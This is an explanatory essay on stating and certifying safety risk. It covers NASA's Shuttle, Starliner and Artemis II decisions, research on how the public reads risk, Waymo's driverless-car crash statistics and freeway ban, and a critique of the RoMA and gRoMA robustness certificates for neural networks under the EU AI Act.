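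The engines' turbine blades had a similar history. Their acceptance threshold was changed to fit new results, and a threshold changed that way can't reject anything. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half as long as two sample engines had run without failure. After inspectors found cracks in blades that had run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit became 1,375 seconds. This removed the factor of two and set the limit at a time when a blade had already cracked. Some people at NASA then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

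The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that the managers who approved the launch had followed NASA's rules. Those rules required quantitative data to stop a launch, and the engineers worried about the cold that morning had little. They had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although it would have been more sensible to require evidence that it was safe.

### A number in the contract

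By the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA put its risk at 1 in 90, SpaceNews reported. NASA's 2014 contracts with Boeing and SpaceX set a stricter requirement for the commercial capsules that followed, with a loss-of-crew probability no higher than 1 in 270. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays* defines this as the chance that one or more crew members die or suffer permanent disability because of how the system performs.

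The companies could not verify a risk of 1 in 270 by flying, because showing it at 95% confidence would take 808 missions without a loss. They had to calculate the risk instead, and the result depended on the model. NASA revised its estimates of space debris during the work, and some calculations included protective measures that others left out.

The threshold also varied within NASA. The programme office used 1 in 270, the chief safety officer 1 in 200 and the certification review 1 in 150. A capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 180 would have met the certification review's threshold but not the other two. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, asked NASA to settle how it would determine its risk tolerance. NASA recorded that Boeing had met the 1 in 270 requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020.

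### Starliner comes home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule had thus met the requirement on paper almost five years before NASA decided not to bring a crew home in it. In June 2024 it carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and five of the 28 small thrusters that steer the capsule cut out during the approach, though four later recovered.

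Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Starliner would need its thrusters to hold its position during the burn that takes it out of orbit, but engineers still couldn't agree how likely the thrusters were to fail on the way home. Boeing considered the return safe enough, but in August NASA chose to send the capsule back empty and have the astronauts wait for a SpaceX Crew Dragon.

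NASA could make this decision without settling the argument, because it had an alternative it understood better. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the engineers thought the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 1,000 and the other half thought it was 1 in 50. Someone who trusted both groups equally would put it at about 1 in 95, far worse than the 1 in 270 required of either capsule. The pessimists' estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, so the average would hardly change if the optimists lowered their estimate to 1 in 100,000.

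The empty Starliner landed safely in September, but this is weak evidence about who was right, since a capsule with a 1 in 50 risk would land safely 98% of the time. NASA later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the category for deaths or more than $2 million in damage. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the delay in using that label on concern for the programme's reputation, and was more troubled by poor decision-making and leadership than by the hardware.

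### No number for Artemis II

In March 2026 NASA was preparing to send four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, the second flight of its Space Launch System rocket. After a two-day readiness review, reporters repeatedly asked how risky the mission was. Lori Glaze, who ran the responsible directorate, replied, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it" (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets had historically failed on about half of their first flights, that an established programme might expect a failure rate of 1 in 50, and that Artemis II was probably somewhere in between.

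Honeycutt was talking about the chance that the mission would not go exactly to plan, which is much higher than the chance that the crew would die. Wall's article nevertheless calls the range consistent with figures from NASA's inspector general, who had just published a risk of 1 in 30 for the first Artemis landing missions. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* reports that 1 in 30 is a threshold for loss of crew. Artemis II was also not a landing mission. Wattles noted in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that NASA had assessed a 1 in 125 chance of losing the Orion capsule on the uncrewed first flight, but NASA gave no equivalent figure for the second flight.

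Honeycutt had good reason to distrust the models, which ranked small meteoroids and orbital debris as the largest danger even though both Shuttle losses began with events during launch. Benjamin and colleagues describe this problem, and NASA could have applied their remedy by publishing a range for the scenarios it had modelled, plus an allowance for the rest and the reasons for that allowance. Because NASA refused to give any figure, the public had to rely on numbers that described other events.

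The review did discuss at length the danger posed by Orion's heat shield, which had come back from the first flight with cracks and missing pieces. NASA planned to protect the crew by changing the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Some outside critics thought this inadequate, but nobody at the review recorded a dissent. The crew launched on 1 April and returned safely, and NASA (2026) reported in October that the heat shield had performed as expected. The flight is good evidence about the heat shield on that path, but only weak evidence about the overall risk. A mission succeeds 97% of the time if the risk is 1 in 30 and 99.7% if it is 1 in 300, so one success barely favors the lower figure.

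### How people read a stated risk

Experiments suggest that people misread risks stated in words more than risks stated in numbers, and that giving an honest range reduces trust only slightly. These findings weaken two reasons an agency might have for withholding a number, namely that the public will misread it and that admitting uncertainty could reduce trust in the agency.

Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing probability terms that US intelligence agencies define numerically. "Very unlikely", for instance, means 5% to 20%. Without the definitions, people's interpretations agreed with the official meaning 32% of the time. When the range followed the term in brackets, agreement rose to 66%. Putting the definitions in a separate table or a pop-up note made little difference, so defining terms in a report's appendix probably doesn't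 help much either.

The pattern holds across languages. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested sentences from the UN climate panel's reports on 25 samples of people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and adding numerical ranges again helped. Even the panel's most extreme term, "exceptionally unlikely", is too broad for safety claims. It covers everything from 0% to 1%, so NASA's managers and engineers could both have used it to describe the Shuttle's risk and believed they agreed.

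*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as migration, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

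*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test during the pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source. In a further experiment, vague statements of uncertainty slightly reduced trust in both.

These participants read public statistics, and none had to approve a launch. An older study by Johnson and Slovic (1995) is closer to the subject, since its participants read invented news stories about environmental health risks. Some took a range as a sign that the agency was honest, and some took it as a sign of incompetence. An agency that gives a range should therefore explain why the range can't be narrower.

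### A model certificate

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to use an AI system that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. Its certificate could read as follows:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event | The system passes a prescription that two senior pharmacists both consider life-threatening. |
| Exposure | Doctors in these hospitals write about 2,000 such prescriptions a year. |
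| Failure bound | The system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, or an average of two a year at most. |
| Confidence level | 99%, from 4,603 test prescriptions without a miss. |
| Assumptions | Next year's dangerous prescriptions resemble the 2026 records from which the testers drew their random sample. The test results are independent, and the pharmacists recognised every miss. The 99% does not cover doubt about these assumptions. |
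| Not tested | Children under two, drugs approved after June 2026, and records that someone has falsified. |
| Withdrawal | The certificate lapses if the supplier changes the model or its drug database, if the hospitals confirm five misses within a year, or on 31 December 2027. |

The exposure matters because a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds negligible but would give the hospitals an 86% chance of at least one miss in a year. A single miss should lead to an investigation, but it doesn't show that the bound is false. If the true rate were at the bound, five or more misses would occur in only about 5% of years, so that many would be good grounds for withdrawing the system. The hospitals may want a stricter rule if each miss is likely to kill someone.

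Suppose the supplier had written "no significant risk found" instead. That wording would be equally accurate after 44 tests without a miss, which at the same 99% confidence allow a failure probability of up to 10%, or 200 misses a year. A hospital manager couldn't tell which of the two cases applied, or whether anyone had tested prescriptions for infants. The sentence would also stay in the file after the supplier replaced the model, whereas the certificate would lapse.

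## Driverless cars: widening use as evidence accumulates

NASA flew the Shuttle only 135 times, too few to measure its risk precisely. A fleet of driverless taxis covers millions of miles a week, so evidence about its safety accumulates much faster. But most of that evidence comes after regulators have let the cars carry passengers, so companies have widened their use in stages, usually city by city, as the evidence comes in.

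### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, the number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no higher than this, at 95% confidence, is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

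A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance.

Even this figure assumes that the cars cause no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The test would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car 20% safer has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer has a 26% chance of failing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

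Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human injury rate. Test driving before release could therefore provide some evidence about injury rates but almost none about death rates. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ requirement creates a similar obstacle for flight software.

Simulation can help estimate the risk of rare crashes. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes importance sampling, in which engineers deliberately over-test dangerous situations and then weight each result by how often the situation occurs in use. Suppose the car in front brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and 1,000 simulations of this situation produce five crashes. The estimated chance of such a crash is 0.005 × 1/10,000, or one in two million trips. Random simulation would need about two million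 trips to produce one such crash. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the one-in-10,000 figure. Engineers may also overlook some dangerous situations, so DNV's method reserves some tests for ordinary driving.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has a long enough record to compare injuries. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The reductions that Waymo reports imply these approximate counts:

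| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals here are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the human crash rate is known exactly. This assumption makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

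Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage data from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

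*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier comparison, covered 7.1 million miles, so the record has grown almost fortyfold in under three years. But the cities get little snow, and the data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

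The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. From the crash reports, its researchers kept only the 64 crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers for all such crashes and 81% below for those with injuries. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. The overall result varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

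IIHS criticized the federal reporting system more than the cars. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The institute's president said the system wasn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

These figures don't establish whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare death rates, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or worse could include no deaths or several. The drop in serious injuries is good indirect evidence of fewer deaths if the two fall in proportion, which is plausible because the cars don't speed or have drunk drivers. But a rare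 fault that usually kills might not show up in the injury figures.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to react. Humans had caused these crashes, so the simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

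### Adding miles to what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation counts only the miles a car has driven as evidence of its safety. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions, and that these justify some confidence before it drives at all. He prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

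Conservative Bayesian inference answers this without asking the assessor for a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor makes a single statement, for example a confidence of θ that the car's failure rate is no higher than a design goal, g. The calculation then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit the statement, as in the worst case that Bishop and colleagues worked out for software. Suppose the claim to support is that the rate is no higher than some larger value, p. In the worst case, the rate is exactly g if the assessor is right, and just above p if the assessor is wrong. (If it were far above p, crashes would soon reveal it.) After n miles without a failure, the odds that the claim is true are at least

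θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − g)n)

Take p to be the human death rate and g a tenth of it. The number of miles needed without a death then depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence in the design goal before driving | Miles without a death for 95% confidence of matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, so a weak prior argument does not reduce the mileage needed under these worst-case assumptions. One who starts with 90% confidence needs about a quarter as many. Someone therefore has to check the engineering evidence behind a figure like 90% as carefully as the mileage.

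### Widening use in steps

The same formula can guide how fast to expand. Suppose human drivers in a city have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about the average in Waymo's comparison. An assessor is 80% sure that a new driverless car's rate is at most 0.02. For the first million miles, trained drivers sit ready to take over, and when one does, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. After that the cars drive alone, and the company doubles the total mileage at each stage as long as no serious crash occurs.

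With n in millions of miles, the failure bound at 95% confidence is 0.02 + 1.56/n crashes per million miles:

| Miles so far without a serious crash | Failure bound per million miles | Crashes expected in the next stage at that bound | Crashes expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.58 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 million | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 million | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 million | 0.21 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
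| 16 million | 0.12 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

The bound falls almost as fast as the mileage grows, so each doubling exposes the public to about the same number of crashes, fewer than two. Early on, the bound is much higher than the human crash rate, but the short distance driven limits the number of crashes. A company that went straight from one million miles to 16 million could expect about 24 serious crashes if its true crash rate equaled the initial bound.

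The company also needs a rule for what to do after a crash, because a car that exactly meets the design goal has a 27% chance of at least one serious crash within 16 million miles. The formula applies only to a record with no crashes. After a crash, the least favourable belief is that a car meeting the goal would never crash, and the crash has disproved that. The assessor must therefore also state the lowest plausible crash rate.

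If that rate is 0.005 per million miles, one crash in the first 16 million miles lowers the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers from 98.6% to 69%. The company should then stop expanding until the fleet reaches 27 million miles in total without a second crash, which would bring the confidence back to 95%.

### New software and new cities

These calculations assume that neither the car nor its use changes, but in practice both do. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. The pooled record shows that the releases have been good on average. It supports the newest release only to the extent that this release resembles the earlier ones. Waymo relies on separate checks to approve each release.

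An assessor can carry evidence over to a new version by stating the probability that the update made the car worse. Suppose the assessor is 98.6% confident in the old version and 98% sure that the update did no harm. By the union bound, the total doubt is at most 1.4% + 2% = 3.4%. After ten such updates with no new evidence, it could be as high as 21.4%. A large fleet can collect new miles within weeks, but installing an update on every car at once exposes the public to it before those miles are collected. The developer can instead widen the update's use gradually, as with the cars themselves, by sending it to a few cars first.

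A correction may also fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had received new software by the date of that report, in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations it is examining happened after the update.

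Evidence seems to carry over better between cities, at least among those where Waymo already operates. Its rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. But the figures for a newer city can mislead. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average only 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet that was no safer would still have a 15% chance of having none.

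California requires fresh approval for new areas. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* says that in November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed the company to expand to places including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle. Waymo also had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to the state's utilities commission, which approved it in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

### Freeways, where the average said nothing

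Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). It paused these rides the following May because cars had been driving into construction zones. A June recall report described more than a dozen such cases. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to a summary of the recall, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Freeway rides later resumed.

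On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the agency found an "imminent hazard to public safety" even though Waymo had already taken corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide.

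Waymo also filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November in the recall documents, and three more on 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. The other recall concerns police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision after something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

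The 82% reduction in injury crashes is consistent with all of this because it covers only surface streets. Including freeways might not have revealed the problem, since the incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries. Even a condition that does cause crashes can be hard to detect in an average. Suppose a fleet's crash rate per mile is 82% lower than that of human drivers on 99% of its miles and five times theirs on the remaining 1%. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.18 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.23 times the human rate, which is still a 77% reduction.

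The remedy is to report results separately for each condition, because any average depends on the operating profile (the mix of conditions). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes an image classifier that testers could honestly score at 94% or 86%, depending on the mix of cats and dogs in the test pictures.

Before reopening the freeways, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter's account of these conditions gives no figure for "reliably", but the zero-failure formula could supply one. If the cars met 299 closures representative of those in normal service and entered none, that would show a failure probability below 1% per closure at 95% confidence. Showing a probability below 0.1% would take 2,995 closures. The number of closures matters far more here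 than the number of freeway miles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it could collect this evidence without relying on the software to protect road workers.

### Releasing before the proof is complete

The choice of benchmark also affects how much evidence a company needs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the human average Waymo uses. Kalra and Paddock cite figures of 41% of fatal crashes involving drunk drivers, 10% distracted drivers and 2.5% tired drivers. If all those crashes were removed from the human record and the mileage stayed the same, the death rate would fall by about half, and the required 275 million miles would rise to roughly 590 million. An exact benchmark would also require knowing how many miles sober and attentive people drive, and Waymo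 says such data aren't readily available.

The argument for releasing cars before such proof exists is that delay also causes deaths. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, the research institute that published Kalra and Paddock's report. The modelling found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads. At that death toll, if driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 20% safer, a year's delay would lead to about 650 more deaths. Proving that 20% improvement statistically takes 11 billion miles of driving, so a regulator who required the proof in advance would in effect ban the cars.

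Critics reply that early release puts risk on people who never agreed to it, such as pedestrians, who can't choose which cars are on the street. Strigini raises the ethics of transferring risk between present and future road users, and notes that the argument for early release depends on a prediction that the cars will make roads much safer. Kalra and Paddock favor pilot programmes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, along with rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as they learn.

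Waymo's record on city streets addresses much of the objection. Crashes that injure pedestrians are 93% less common than with human drivers, and crashes that injure cyclists are 86% less common, so people outside the cars seem to benefit too. That doesn't compensate the people Waymo cars hit, such as the child struck near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but removing the cars from those streets would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. There is no comparable record for freeways, and the repeated incursions put road workers at risk for a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

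## A proposed statistical certificate for neural networks under the EU AI Act

California wants proof that Waymo's cars "reliably" handle construction zones, but apparently hasn't specified how reliable they must be. The European Union's AI Act is similarly vague about a much wider range of products. It requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or detect skin cancer, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority replace "appropriate" with a number and that developers then use statistical testing to show that their neural networks meet it.

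### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) examines what a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must decide before calling the system accurate enough. Its main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. If 2 moles in 1,000 are melanomas, a program that labels every mole harmless is 99.8% accurate but finds no cancer.

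The provider therefore has to choose what to measure. Overall accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm, although only the missed cancer is likely to kill the patient. The provider could report the share of cancers found and the share of alarms that are real, or merge the two into one score that is easier to compare but harder to interpret. The provider also has to choose the test pictures. A set with the right proportions of women and dark-skinned patients may still contain very few dark-skinned women. Finally, the provider has to set an acceptance threshold. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than the dermatologist, but software that only supplements visits to a family doctor might be useful with a lower score.

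In most cases providers also assess their own compliance, although some products, including many medical devices, need an outside assessor. Technical standards are supposed to help, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to describe procedures and let the provider choose the threshold. Enforcement agencies can later challenge that choice.

These standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites this delay among its reasons. Duties for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and duties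 for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time. The extra time would be long enough to agree on some thresholds, but the new dates don't require anyone to do so.

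### Setting the number before the test

Levy and Perl divide certification into two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the input domain (the range of variation the system must tolerate, such as sensor noise or different phrasings of a question). The developer then tests the system with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy developed with other colleagues. The system passes only if the upper bound on its failure probability does not exceed the authority's limit.

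The tools need only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside assessor could repeat the test without seeing the developer's model. The developer must test again after a material update or a change in how people use the system.

The first stage is the stronger half of the proposal. Engineering can't settle how many missed cancers to accept, and a threshold is hard to adjust after disappointing results if someone else has already published it. NASA made that kind of adjustment with its cracked turbine blades. The second stage depends on whether the tools can produce the required bound.

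### How RoMA scores one picture

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe a method for estimating how often small random changes to one input would make a network give a confident wrong answer. For a picture, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture, each with small random changes to its pixels.
2. For each copy, record the network's highest confidence score for any label other than the one it gave the original.
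3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and test again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and use the bell curve to estimate what share of all possible copies would score above a chosen threshold, such as 60%.

The transformation, called Box–Cox, replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ. Software picks the λ that brings the transformed scores closest to a bell curve. The method uses a curve because failures may be too rare to appear in a sample. If the transformed scores follow the curve, a few hundred copies can be enough to estimate the chance of a failure that none of them showed.

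In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 copies of a picture. The scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, which gives the picture a robustness score of about 96%.

This score is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts as failures only the 4% of copies on which a wrong label gets more than 60% confidence. A wrong label wins whenever it gets more than 50%, which by the same curve happens on about 49% of the copies. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when it is unsure. That makes sense if an operator has time to respond, but not for an automatic brake. The authority would therefore have to set the confidence threshold as well. This is easy to overlook because Levy and Perl use the letter δ for both this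 threshold and the acceptable failure probability.

### From single pictures to a category

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend the method to a whole category, such as pictures of airplanes. Their tool draws a sample of pictures, runs RoMA on each one that the network labels correctly, and averages the scores. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For n independent scores that must all lie within a range of width r, the chance that the average overstates the true robustness by t or more is at most

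e^(−2nt²/r²)

The certificate was tested on a network trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The test used 100 pictures per category and counted a shift of at least 0.07 in the network's confidence as a failure. Average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, where the test concentrated on a single type of airliner. The airplane score alone would imply a failure rate of 0.09%, but adding the margin t of five percentage points raises the bound to about 5.1%.

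Even the 5.1% figure depends on a doubtful choice of r. A robustness score can be anything from 0 to 1, so r should be 1. The gRoMA test used a range of five standard deviations on either side of the average, calculated from the observed scores. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no score can fall outside, and a hundred high scores don't rule out a very low one. With r = 1, the reported chance of exceeding the margin rises from under 0.16% for every category to 61%. Keeping that chance at 1% would require a margin of about 15 points.

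There is a simpler way to estimate the same quantity. gRoMA's average failure rate is the chance that one random change to one random picture causes a failure. A tester could take a new picture for every trial, change it once and count the failures, with no need for a bell curve. The zero-failure formula then gives the bound. The table compares the number of pictures the two methods need at 99% confidence if neither finds any failures:

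| Failure bound | Counting failures | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 23,026 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. This conservatism makes the inequality almost useless for low failure probabilities.

RoMA is attractive because it gets a thousand or more trials out of each picture, and good test pictures can be expensive. But repeated changes to one picture can't replace new pictures, just as paraphrases of one prompt can't replace new prompts. Even if the network had a perfect score on 100 pictures, we could only conclude with 99% confidence that it fails every time on at most 4.5% of all pictures.

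### A braking system without measurements

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with automatic emergency braking, in which a network has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. They borrow aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among three conditions: glare, a scratched lens, and electronic noise from an aging sensor. They weight each condition's failure rate by how often the condition occurs.

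They give noise a weight of 1, because it is always present, but no figures for the others. Suppose there is glare during 2% of driving hours and the lens is scratched during 0.1%. The authority could then allow 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour from noise, 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of glare and 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with a scratched lens, since

4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.02 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹

This is a sensible way to divide up a limit, and it resembles the sum over scenarios in a reactor's risk assessment. But Levy and Perl don't name a network, report how many pictures were tested or give a measured failure rate, and they leave the certification of a real system to future work. Their example shows how the parts of a certificate would fit together but provides no evidence that a developer could obtain one.

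The limit is also per hour, whereas gRoMA estimates failures per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if a single misread picture could cause an accident, the limit per picture would be about 10⁻¹⁴. In practice a braking system can compare successive pictures and ignore an isolated mistake. The limit per picture could then be much looser, but engineers would have to test the complete system to find out how much. Cars are also an odd example because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle legislation and doesn't apply its accuracy duty to them directly.

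### Failures beyond the sample

According to Levy and Perl, the tools compute a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the true failure rate. The main reason to doubt this is the assumption that the network's scores follow a bell curve. Of the 10,000 CIFAR10 pictures that Levy and Katz tested, fewer than 13% gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for 90% of the pictures in one experiment and 82% of the runs in another, which varied the size of the changes. The averages leave out the rest, and those pictures may well be the ones on which the network behaves most erratically.

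Passing the normality test shows only that the sample contained no clear evidence against normality. Suppose that one random change in 10,000 makes the network confidently wrong, while the scores for all other changes follow a bell curve. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of containing none of these failures. Such a sample would probably pass the test, and RoMA might report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁴.

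Levy and Perl warn that missing a narrow region of failures could lead to an unsafe system being certified. This warning is hard to reconcile with calling the bound definitive. RoMA gives an estimate, and at very low probabilities its accuracy depends on the shape of a curve in a region with no data.

Levy and Perl also rely on a comparison with exact results. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an algorithm that divides up all possible inputs to compute exactly what fraction cause a failure. The two agreed to within one percentage point on six small artificial networks. The exact algorithm failed to finish within 24 hours on any of the five ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in the comparison, so RoMA's scores of 97.2% to 99.2% for them are unconfirmed. Levy and Perl's account gives the impression that the two methods agreed on these networks too.

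The six artificial networks failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs. RoMA estimated a failure rate of 9.6% for the best network, one percentage point too low. That is accurate enough to rank poor networks, but the error would be ten times an acceptance threshold of 0.1%. RoMA's estimates were too low for four of the six networks, whereas an upper bound should not be below the actual failure rate.

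### Typing errors and free text

The method works less well on language. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of BERT, a fairly small language model, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with near-synonyms, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of the sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they instead replaced single letters to imitate typos, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation.

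Even so, RoMA's average estimates for typing errors, 94.44% and 93.94%, were close to the 94.61% and 93.84% found by checking every possible replacement. This is encouraging for comparisons between models, but Levy and colleagues accept that without a normal distribution, such a result is not guaranteed to carry over to other inputs.

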